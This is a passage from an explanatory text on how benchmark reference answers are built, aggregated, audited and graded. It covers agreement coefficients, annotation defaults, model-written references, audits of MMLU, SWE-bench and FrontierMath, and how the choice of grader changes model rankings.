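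But that certainty is justified only if the model's assumptions hold. The model assumes that every item has a single true label and that annotators' answers are independent given that label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls independence the key assumption. Misleading items violate it. If most annotators make the same mistake, the procedure will count their agreement as evidence of accuracy and lower its estimate of accuracy for the few who answered correctly. When Kohli applied the model to the nine language models, it did slightly worse than majority vote on one inference dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%).

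The model also treats a consistent difference in interpretation as error. If two of the shop's annotators always rank damage above lateness, the model will estimate that they are bad at recognising late-delivery complaints.

### Kappa and alpha

Dataset builders often support their reference answers with an agreement coefficient. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who label emails at random will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both correct for this with the same formula:

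coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two coefficients differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Suppose two annotators mark 100 emails as urgent or not. Both call 40 urgent and another 40 not urgent, but only the first annotator calls the remaining 20 urgent, so they agree on 80% of the emails.

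Kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own rate of using each label. The first calls 60% of the emails urgent and the second 40%, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.48) ÷ 0.52 = 0.62. Alpha pools all the labels, of which half are "urgent", so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and alpha is 0.60. (Krippendorff's full definition includes a correction for small samples, which makes almost no difference here.) Alpha is a little lower because the annotators' different rates of using "urgent" reduce chance agreement in kappa but not in alpha. Artstein and Poesio suggest that versions of alpha that weight some disagreements more heavily may suit many labelling tasks better, but warn that the values of these versions are even harder to interpret.

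Neither formula includes the right answer. Passonneau and Carpenter note that two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question have a coefficient of 1. A more realistic case comes from a dataset of names that one of the two researchers helped to build. The annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, and each name that both missed counted as an agreement.

The coefficients also depend on how common each label is. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time and err independently agree on 82% of emails. If half the emails are urgent, kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are urgent, chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to 0.25, although the annotators are as accurate as before. We therefore can't compare the kappas of two datasets unless their labels are similarly balanced.

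Passonneau and Carpenter give a more extreme example of this problem, in which two "90% accurate" annotators get a coefficient of −0.053 when one label covers 95% of items. However, their calculation uses 90% as the rate of agreement, not accuracy. It therefore describes two annotators who each give the rare label to 5% of items but never to the same item, and a coefficient near zero seems fair for them.

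Aggregating human labels can itself raise their agreement with a model's labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models' labels with those of three human coders. For the same model outputs, alpha was 0.08 higher on average against the coders' majority vote than against individual coders. Voting removes individual mistakes, which is a good reason for agreement to rise, but it also removes minority readings. The higher alpha doesn't show which of these caused the increase.

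### An undocumented rule in a six-language benchmark

Few datasets keep enough of their annotation record for anyone to measure what the aggregation rule did to the scores. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, had such a record for a benchmark on finding personal data in customer-service texts. It covers 24,939 texts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic. Two annotators, A and B, independently marked each name, phone number, address and so on. (The letters stand for a first and second pass through the data, since the record doesn't identify individuals.)

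A third pass was supposed to settle disagreements between A and B, but it skipped some of them. In those cases, the software that assembled the reference kept A's version 98.7% of the time. This default decided the reference for about one text in ten overall and one in six in Arabic, but no released description of the benchmark mentions it. Where the third pass did take place, the reference matched B in 42.3% of disagreements and A in 38.5%.

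The record also includes annotations that experts made from scratch for about a tenth of the texts. Kulshreshtha and colleagues could therefore score the same output on 2,628 texts against two references, the one that shipped with the benchmark and the experts'. They used F1, which here is twice the number of marked passages that the output and the reference share, divided by the number marked in the output plus the number marked in the reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. A passage counts as shared only if its start, end and type all match.

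| Output scored | Shipped reference | Expert reference | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 (3.23 to 6.27) |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 (0.26 to 3.37) |
| A's lead over B | 2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 (1.97 to 3.87) |

A is clearly ahead of B under one reference and level with it under the other, although neither output changed. Most of the disagreement is about boundaries, such as whether "Dr." is part of a name. Where A and B marked exactly the same passage, they gave it the same type about 97% of the time. An exact-match score counts a difference in boundaries as a miss, though neither convention for "Dr." is obviously wrong.

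The results vary by language. In Hindi, A led B by 3.97 points under the shipped reference and trailed it by 1.30 points under the experts' reference. The second difference was not significant on its own (the interval runs from −4.39 to 1.55), so we can't conclude that B is better. The 5.27-point change between the two comparisons was significant.

In Swedish, A's score differed by only 0.78 points, but the interval was wide, from −7.42 to 6.58, so the result is better described as inconclusive than as the "clean null" Kulshreshtha and colleagues call it. They explain it by the experts' own tendency to side with A in Swedish, since swapping two references with the same preference shouldn't change much. This explanation doesn't fit their figures well. The shipped reference favoured A in Swedish by 12.9 points (the gap between how often it matched A exactly and how often it matched B), and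 the experts' reference favoured A by 5.3. The difference of 7.6 points is about the same as in the six languages together. A's lead over B also shrank by 3.53 points in Swedish, narrowly missing significance after correction for multiple tests.

A more serious limitation is that both outputs came from human annotators whose work was partly copied into the released reference, so part of A's score comes from comparing A's labels with themselves. On the 135 texts where the reference copied neither annotator, A's lead disappeared, but that sample is far too small to be conclusive. No model's output went into the reference, so a model's score would probably depend less on the choice than A's did, though a model that happened to draw boundaries the way A does would still benefit.

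Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend publishing a *reference-sensitivity band* next to a benchmark's scores. To compute it, the evaluator holds the outputs fixed, swaps one defensible reference for another and reports how much the scores change. Kulshreshtha and colleagues use the upper end of the interval for the largest overall change, which is 6.3 points with A's output and 3.4 with B's. The band isn't a significance test, and it could be much smaller for another benchmark. But every gap between A and B under the shipped reference, overall and in each language, is smaller than 6.3 points.

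### Reference answers written by models

A benchmark's makers can also have a language model write the reference answers. Khan and Kumar (2026) did this in *PolyRoute* for a test much like the shop's, in which a system sends support messages in 12 languages to billing, technical support or "other". They asked the model Qwen3.8-27B to write messages for a given department. They then had the same model choose a department for each message without seeing its label, and kept the 90.8% of messages for which its choice matched the label. As a check, they had a model from a different family, gemma4-31b, label the 322 final test items, and its labels matched the stored ones for 97.2% of them.

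This is good evidence that the labels aren't quirks of one model. For a message asking for a refund, it may be enough. But the filter had already removed messages on which Qwen gave inconsistent answers, and other models would probably have disagreed on many of those too. The remaining messages were easy enough for a simple classifier that counts words and letter sequences to score 91.9%. Agreement was also lower for the vaguer category, "other", at 92.0% against about 99% for the other two departments. No person labelled the messages, so the figure doesn't measure how often a support team would have made the same choice.

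The second model, gemma4-31b, also has the highest score on PolyRoute's leaderboard, at 97.2%. That score is its rate of agreement with the labels. If both models misjudge a message in the same way, the wrong label appears to be confirmed and gemma4-31b gets a point for matching it.

Models often share mistakes of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Using models from different companies may help only a little, since errors in Kohli's panel were almost as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same one. When all nine models in that panel gave the same label, it differed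 from the human majority 9.1% of the time.

### Reference answers suggested by models

A compromise is to show annotators a model's answer and let them correct it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the model's later score. In a preregistered experiment, 410 annotators tagged themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism" about vaccines, in excerpts from community conversations. Five annotators tagged each excerpt, and a tag entered the reference if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama.

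GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 (on a scale of 0 to 1) and Llama 0.44 when scored against the unaided reference for 200 excerpts. With the same tags, each model scored 0.79 against a reference from annotators who had seen that model's suggestions. Agreement between annotators rose as well. Only 8% of GPT-4's tags were given by all five annotators when they worked unaided, compared with 38% when the interface highlighted those tags in advance. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of quality would have preferred the assisted reference.

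The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. "Basing decisions on data" was among the rarest themes in the unaided reference, with four excerpts, but had 19 when annotators saw GPT-4's tags. Schroeder and colleagues can't say how much of the change was undue influence, because people choosing from 20 tags may overlook some that apply, and a suggestion could remind them. The suggestions didn't save the annotators any time.

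An older experiment with sentence parsing separates the two explanations better. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), trained students made three references for the same 360 sentences. They made one by correcting another student's analysis, and the other two by correcting the output of an automatic parser, Turbo for one and RBG for the other. On the reference based on a student's analysis, the parsers practically tied, with Turbo analysing 82.3% of words correctly and RBG 82.1%. Turbo led by 89.2% to 84.9% on the reference made from its own output, and RBG led by 87.9% to 84.4% on the one made from its own.

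Another student then judged the differences without knowing where each version came from. The judges preferred the human-made version 57% to 64% of the time, so correcting a parser's output had made the reference worse overall. The harm came mainly from mistakes specific to one parser. Where both parsers had given the same answer and a student had approved it, the judges preferred the human version only 52% to 58% of the time. This somewhat supports using agreement between models as a check, at least in a task with detailed rules.

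Annotators don't accept every label a model suggests. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many wrong suggestions, including 99 cases in which the model had labelled an unrelated tweet as a comment on the topic. But the number of corrections doesn't show how many wrong suggestions the students accepted.

One precaution is to have annotators record their own answer before they see the model's, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what a text reveals about its speaker. Seeing the model's answer afterwards can still help them catch oversights. Annotators had missed, for example, that an Italian speaker who complains "This doesn't look vegetarian!" is probably vegetarian. But if experts recheck only the items on which the model and the annotators disagree, the model's score can only stay the same or rise, because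 reference answers that already match the model's are never changed.

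## What audits of published benchmarks have found

In an audit, reviewers check a published benchmark's items and reference answers for faults. Some check every item or a random sample. Others check only items that look suspicious, usually because models repeatedly get them wrong, so the fault rate they find doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. An "error rate" may cover only wrong reference answers, or it may also include ambiguous items, garbled text and tests that reject correct solutions.

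### From a few per cent to two in five

Early audits found modest error rates. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten common machine-learning test sets and found that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, according to Nananukul and Kejriwal's *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) re-annotated by hand 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of questions in the full test contain errors. The errors were unevenly spread across subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions analysed had an error, so a model's virology score meant little even though its overall score was roughly right.

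Benchmark makers have since written much harder questions, and audits of these questions have found far more faults. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had outside experts judge each question, its final answer and its written solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts then reviewed all the evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as "uncertain".

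Some revisions changed only the written solution, which isn't used in scoring, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the reference answers were wrong. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many revisions affect scoring. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points where the question or answer had changed, and 9.95 points over the whole set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95 ÷ 38.0, or about 26%, of the set, which is still four times the rate in MMLU.

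Experts may have disagreed about the 689 uncertain questions, or the answers may depend on an unstated assumption or on knowledge the team lacked. The share of uncertain questions varied by subject. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues judged 36.8% of the answers wrong and 59.6% right, leaving few uncertain. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers, and most of the rest were uncertain.

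Whether a reference answer is wrong can depend on how one reads the question. One item is about the acceptance rate to expect in speculative decoding when the same model serves as both draft and target. In this method, the draft model proposes words and the target model accepts each with probability min(1, P_target ÷ P_draft). The original answer was "less than 1", because rounding on real hardware makes the two probabilities differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1 and classed the original as an incorrect answer. They are right about the algorithm, but someone who ran this check on a real machine might well see a rate below 1.

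The highest error rate is in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI made up of unpublished mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and each has an objective answer, a number or other mathematical object that a program can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Human reviewers then went through the set.

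The second version followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrects 135 problems and removes 12, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%. If all of those faults caused right answers to be marked wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 58% on the first version. The difficulty of the problems probably explains much of the error rate. A problem that takes a specialist several days to solve takes about as long to check, and few people can check it.

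### Coding tests that accept one solution

In coding benchmarks, the reference answer is usually a set of hidden tests. SWE-bench uses bug reports and feature requests that open-source developers have already resolved. The model is given the report or request and the code, writes a change, and passes if all the tests succeed. But the developers wrote many of those tests to check their own change, so when a request is vague, a change based on a different reading of it can fail.

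In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such problems by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and released a cleaned set of 500, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review of 138 of the 500, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation; in 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description never mentions; and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

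One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the request, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Another task comes from a change that fixed three issues in a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

Unlike an ordinary wrong answer key, these tests accept a correct solution, the developers' own, but they reject other valid ones. The faults affect 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed 362 of the tasks in this audit.

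OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks. Later the same year it audited that one too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final judgement, and classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each one, and their verdicts put the number at 249 (34.1%). The faults fall into four types:

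- Overly strict tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't give, so they fail working solutions.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other three types mostly lower them. Low coverage was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents' for 4.1%. Perhaps agents find it harder to notice a missing test than one that shouldn't exist. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) also cites UTBoost, a project that added tests to SWE-bench and exposed incorrect solutions that the original tests had accepted.

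The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks. Without some unflagged tasks mixed in, we can't tell how readily they would call any task broken, or how many broken tasks the filter missed. The estimate of about 30% is therefore less certain than the close match between the two reviews suggests.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The model that scored 80.3% passed 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so it passed at least 105 broken ones. If it passed all 249 broken tasks, it solved 338 of the sound ones, or 70%. Its success rate on sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

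A model can pass a broken task because the tests are too weak, it guesses an unstated name, or it has seen the solution before. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the task didn't state, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the release in which the project introduced that parameter.

The improvement is real, though. A pass rate of 23.3% is 170 tasks, so the earlier model solved at most 170 of the 482 sound tasks, while the later model solved at least 338. Even on the least favourable assumptions, the number of sound tasks solved almost doubled.

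### Faults gather where models fail

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve matched the answer key on 1,448 questions, and none matched it on 107. On 94 of those 107, at least eight models chose the same answer.

Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audited 612 questions to check whether the answer keys were at fault. These were the 107 questions that every model missed, the 445 on which the four best models disagreed, and a random 60 that every model had solved. The auditor saw the questions in shuffled order, without the models' answers, and chose its own answer before judging the key. It flagged 136 questions. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined each flag and upheld 125.

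| Questions | Audited | Wrong or outdated key | Another answer equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed | All flags that stood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 19 | 22 | 24 | 65 (61%) |
| Best four models disagree | 445 | 6 | 15 | 39 | 60 (13%) |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 125 flags were for wrong or outdated keys. In the other 100 cases, replacing the key with a different single answer wouldn't solve the problem. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday functioning, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The key is "yes", and all twelve models answered "no". Another question refers to a figure missing from the dataset.

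The method exaggerates the contrast between 61% and zero. A model auditor will rarely flag a key that twelve other models have agreed with, and it will miss a mistake in the key if all the models share it. The sample is also small. Finding no faults in 60 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, or roughly 70 of the 1,448. No clinician reviewed the flags either.

Humanity's Last Exam shows a similar pattern, with human experts making the decisions. Before revision, the seven models in the main comparison scored 8% to 20% on questions whose wording or answer later changed, and 20% to 40% on the whole set. The models' failed attempts helped the experts find suspicious questions, so this comparison isn't independent of the models.

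Something less expected happened after the revision. GPT-5.2 answered 52% of the revised questions correctly, while its published scores imply about 40% on the rest. The unsettled questions may have pulled the second figure down, or the faulty questions may have been easier to begin with. The models could also have influenced the corrections, since the experts had model answers to consult as supporting evidence. (The audit came from Alibaba, and two of the company's own Qwen models were among those tested.)

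A question that most models get wrong may still have a correct key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly. Across 73 questions from three exams, it found two wrong keys. One marked as wrong the correct answer that a survey supported an inference about a population, and the other listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The remaining questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the model couldn't see.

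### Finding suspect items from the pattern of answers

Models may have a low success rate on a question because it is hard or because its reference answer is wrong. Looking at which models fail can often show which explanation is right. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a hard question, so if weak models match the reference answer more often, that answer is worth rechecking.

*Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, makes this precise by estimating the ability of each test-taker together with the properties of each question. In the version used by Land and Bikel, the probability that a model matches the key is

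P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The value a sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the key with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d.

An example question has four options, so c is 0.25, with a set to 2 and b to 0. If the key is right, d should be close to 1, and a weak model (θ = −1) matches the key 34% of the time and a strong one (θ = 1) 91% of the time. If the key is wrong, d should be close to 0, and the weak model matches it 22% of the time and the strong one 3% of the time. The curve for a difficult but sound item is shifted to the right but still rises.

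Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities and then fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. Their indicator is the difference in how well the two versions explain the responses:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model. A positive value means that the answers fit a falling curve better than a rising one. They applied this to 114 models and seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 items with the highest values were mislabelled.

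That figure measures how well one use of model answers predicts another, because GPT-5.4 decided which items were mislabelled by combining the judgements of several strong models. The indicator did only modestly better than a much simpler one, which ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key and scored 91.5%.

The indicator flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. With over 18,000 items unflagged, that 3% amounts to roughly 550 faults. Going by the labelling model's classifications, the indicator therefore found only a little over half of the faulty items.

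The method also works only on items where models disagree. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because those responses don't show whether stronger models do better. All the models got most of these items right, and Land and Bikel separately examined the ones that every model got wrong.

The list of faulty items was also used to look for signs of contamination. One reward model (a model trained to score replies by how much people would like them) agreed with 78% of the detected wrong keys, while comparable models agreed with 38%. A model is unlikely to prefer wrong answers unless it has learned them, so this result is consistent with contamination from the benchmark's data, though excessive tuning to the benchmark could have the same effect.

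*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) used simpler statistics to flag questions for experts to check. One is the *item-total correlation*, which measures whether models that get a question right also tend to score well on the whole test. It should be positive for a sound question. In the best result across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed that 84% of the flagged questions were faulty.

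The simpler statistics assume that a benchmark measures a single ability. If a mathematics test contains one question about Thai grammar, a model that is good at mathematics may do badly on it, and the question will look suspicious even though its reference answer is right. The statistics also miss some bad questions. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, human annotators had already found 88 invalid questions out of 997, and each statistic missed some of them.

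### When models agree against a key

Yue and Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, tested how reliably unanimous disagreement between language models and an answer key indicates that the key is wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reported that their preprint of 1 December 2026 tested twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer and the key was different. The researchers could determine whether the key was right for 63 of these, and it was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them.

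One of the questions is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct. The purchase raises consumer spending and imports by the same amount, and GDP includes the first and subtracts the second. Anyone who knows the definition of GDP can confirm this without trusting the models.

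The earlier review by Gema and colleagues had already caught 34 of the 63 wrong keys, so 29 were new. That review had identified 85 wrong keys among these questions, including those 34. An auditor who relied on unanimous opposition from the models would have missed the other 51, or 60%. The 85 known wrong keys and the 29 new ones make up 2.1% of the questions, well below 6.49%, presumably because the larger figure also counts questions that are faulty in other ways.

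In these results, unanimous disagreement with a key appears to be strong evidence that the key is wrong, provided that the models know the subject well. The models unanimously disagreed with 40% of the wrong keys that the earlier review had found, but with only about one in 900 of the keys not known to be wrong, even if the six unsettled keys are all right. On questions beyond their ability, the models may all disagree with a correct key because they make the same mistake.

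In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured how often a single model is wrong when its repeated answers agree. They sampled eight answers to each medical question from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, where the model did little better than guessing, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong. Errors in the answer keys may explain a few of these "wrong" answers but are unlikely to explain most of them. Asking one model the same question eight times mainly tests whether it is consistent.

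Challenging an answer with contrary evidence can help a little. Wang and colleagues retrieved evidence against unanimous answers and had the model answer again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

Using different models in an audit is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models, which an auditor would want to use, had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

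Letting models confer makes their agreement an even weaker sign that they are right. In one comparison in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), consultation raised the share of medical questions with a unanimous answer from 39.6% to 78.9%, and the share with a unanimous but wrong answer from 5.4% to 20.9%. The accuracy of unanimous answers fell from 86.3% to 73.5%.

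The number of answer options can also affect whether an audit works. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that three models agreed on an answer other than the key for 134 questions in MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. The audit treats these as candidate errors until people have reviewed them. Its methods did not work on a yes/no benchmark, perhaps because any two models that miss a yes/no key must give the same answer.

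Models agreeing on an answer that differs from the key is good evidence that the key is wrong when the models are strong in the subject, answer separately and have several wrong options to choose from. Someone still has to check the key by working out the answer or consulting the original source, as people did for the MMLU keys. For an ambiguous item, no such check may exist, and agreement among models shows only which reading their answers reflect.

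### Three model auditors, three standards

This last difficulty is most serious in preference data, where no calculation or source can settle the answer. Each conversation in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, has two possible replies, and people marked the one they thought more helpful or less harmful. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited its 8,552 test pairs in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*.

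One audit measured how a small model's confidence in each recorded preference changed when the model saw similar pairs as examples, and flagged the 450 pairs with the most unusual changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and judged whether either preference was wrong. It confirmed 191 errors.

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the exercise. Each pair of the three models agreed on only 60% to 68% of the comparisons. At least two models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The number of "errors" therefore varies fivefold depending on how many models must agree. Song and colleagues found that the models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong, much as the Moroccan annotators differed in how readily they called a comment sexist.

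In the audit's control sample of randomly chosen pairs, Gemini disputed 18.4% of the labels, compared with 31.5% for the flagged pairs. Either nearly a fifth of the whole test set is mislabelled, which would be about 1,600 pairs, or Gemini often rejects preferences that people could reasonably hold. No person re-judged the pairs, so the audit can't show which explanation is right. The flagging method does find pairs whose labels Gemini is more likely to dispute, but that alone doesn't show that those labels are wrong.

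The judgments of three other models, which had no part in the verdicts, give those verdicts some support. These models disagreed with the human preference on about 37% of all pairs, on 73% to 83% of the errors Gemini confirmed, and on 87% to 95% of those all three auditors confirmed. But as Song and colleagues acknowledge, language models may share preferences that people don't have. The 38 unanimous cases are the most promising for a human reviewer to start with, and the other 153 that Gemini confirmed are better described as disputed.

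### Checking only the failures

Auditors start with the items a model failed, since faults are most common there. But if they use the results to correct the model's score, the corrected score is too high, because they change wrongly failed answers to passes and leave wrongly passed answers as they are.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 60 of them with wrong answer keys, and a model answers 850 correctly. It is right on 805 of the 940 items with correct keys. On the other 60, it gives 45 right answers, which the benchmark counts as failures, and nine answers that match the wrong key, which the benchmark counts as passes. The model's score is 805 + 9 = 814, or 81.4%.

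An auditor now examines the 186 failures, finds the 45 right answers and gives the model credit for them. The score rises to 859, or 85.9%, when the true figure is 85.0%. The excess is the nine wrong answers that matched a wrong key:

corrected score = true accuracy + share of items wrongly passed

Even a perfect audit of the failures can't remove the second term. Discarding the faulty failures instead of regrading them doesn't remove the problem either, because the faulty passes stay in the set.

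The review of τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks found that, of 112 tasks, eight were wrongly marked as failures and three were wrongly marked as passes. Correcting both would have added five tasks to the agent's total, whereas correcting only the failures would have added eight. The difference could be much larger in coding benchmarks with many low-coverage tests. An auditor who can't check every pass can review a random sample, estimate how many passes are wrong overall and subtract that number from the score.

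## How automated graders add their own errors

Correcting a benchmark's answer key removes only some scoring errors, because a grader still has to decide whether each output matches the key. For a multiple-choice question, it only has to compare two letters. When models answer in their own words, the grader has to recognise paraphrases, and different graders can score the same answer differently.

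### One answer, four graders

The shop's stored answer for the parcel email is "late delivery". Suppose a model answers "The parcel arrived late", which means the same thing. There are four common ways to grade it:

- Exact match compares the two strings, usually after removing capitals and punctuation. They differ, so the answer fails.
- Word overlap counts shared words. *Precision* is the fraction of the output's words that are also in the reference answer, and *recall* is the fraction of the reference answer's words that are also in the output. F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The only shared word is "late", so precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. With a pass mark of 0.5, the answer fails.
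- A model judge with the reference answer reads the email, the output and "late delivery", and decides whether the two answers mean the same. A competent judge passes this one.
- A model judge with a rubric checks the output against written criteria. Suppose there are two: the output names one complaint, and the customer makes that complaint in the email. The answer meets both and passes.

Three other outputs show where each method goes wrong. The verdicts in the last two columns assume that the model judge makes no mistakes.

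| Output | Exact match | Word overlap | Judge with reference | Judge with rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The parcel arrived late" (paraphrase) | Fail | 0.33, fail | Pass | Pass |
| "The contents were broken" (two of five annotators said this) | Fail | 0, fail | Fail | Pass |
| "No late delivery" (contradicts the email) | Fail | 0.80, pass | Fail | Fail |
| "Unhelpful support line" (no annotator chose this) | Fail | 0, fail | Fail | Pass |

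Word overlap gives the contradiction more than twice the score of the paraphrase. The judge with the reference answer grades both correctly but marks the output about broken contents wrong, because the shop stored only the majority's answer. The rubric passes that output, but it also passes the one about the support line, since neither criterion requires the output to name the main complaint. The shop could add a criterion that the output must name lateness or damage, but somebody would then have to choose the acceptable complaints, and the rubric would itself contain reference answers.

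For UPHELD, the conversation dataset from *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, people rated how closely the content of a model's reply matched a professional writer's reply. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with a standard word-overlap measure and 0.58 with a comparison of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The correlations for model judges ranged from 0.23 to 0.40, depending on the prompt. These results don't show that model judges are worse than word overlap, because the paper describes its judges as reference-free, whereas the people rated similarity to a reference, and it uses different correlation coefficients for different kinds of score.

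### A change of judge that reordered five models

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Its makers also trained a low-cost model, Omni-Judge, to decide whether a final answer is equivalent to the reference answer. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised the problem statements to make Omni-MATH-2. They set aside 247 problems that this kind of judge can't grade properly, such as those that ask for a proof. Five models answered the other 4,181, and Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini both graded their answers.

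| Model | Accuracy according to GPT-5 mini | Accuracy according to Omni-Judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% (1st) | 83.4% (3rd) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% (2nd) | 87.0% (1st) |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% (3rd) | 83.5% (2nd) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% (4th) | 77.5% (4th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% (5th) | 74.9% (5th) |

Gemini scored three points higher than Kimi under one automated judge and three and a half points lower under another. The two judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, differed most on hard problems. On the hardest quarter, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and Kimi 3.9 points higher.

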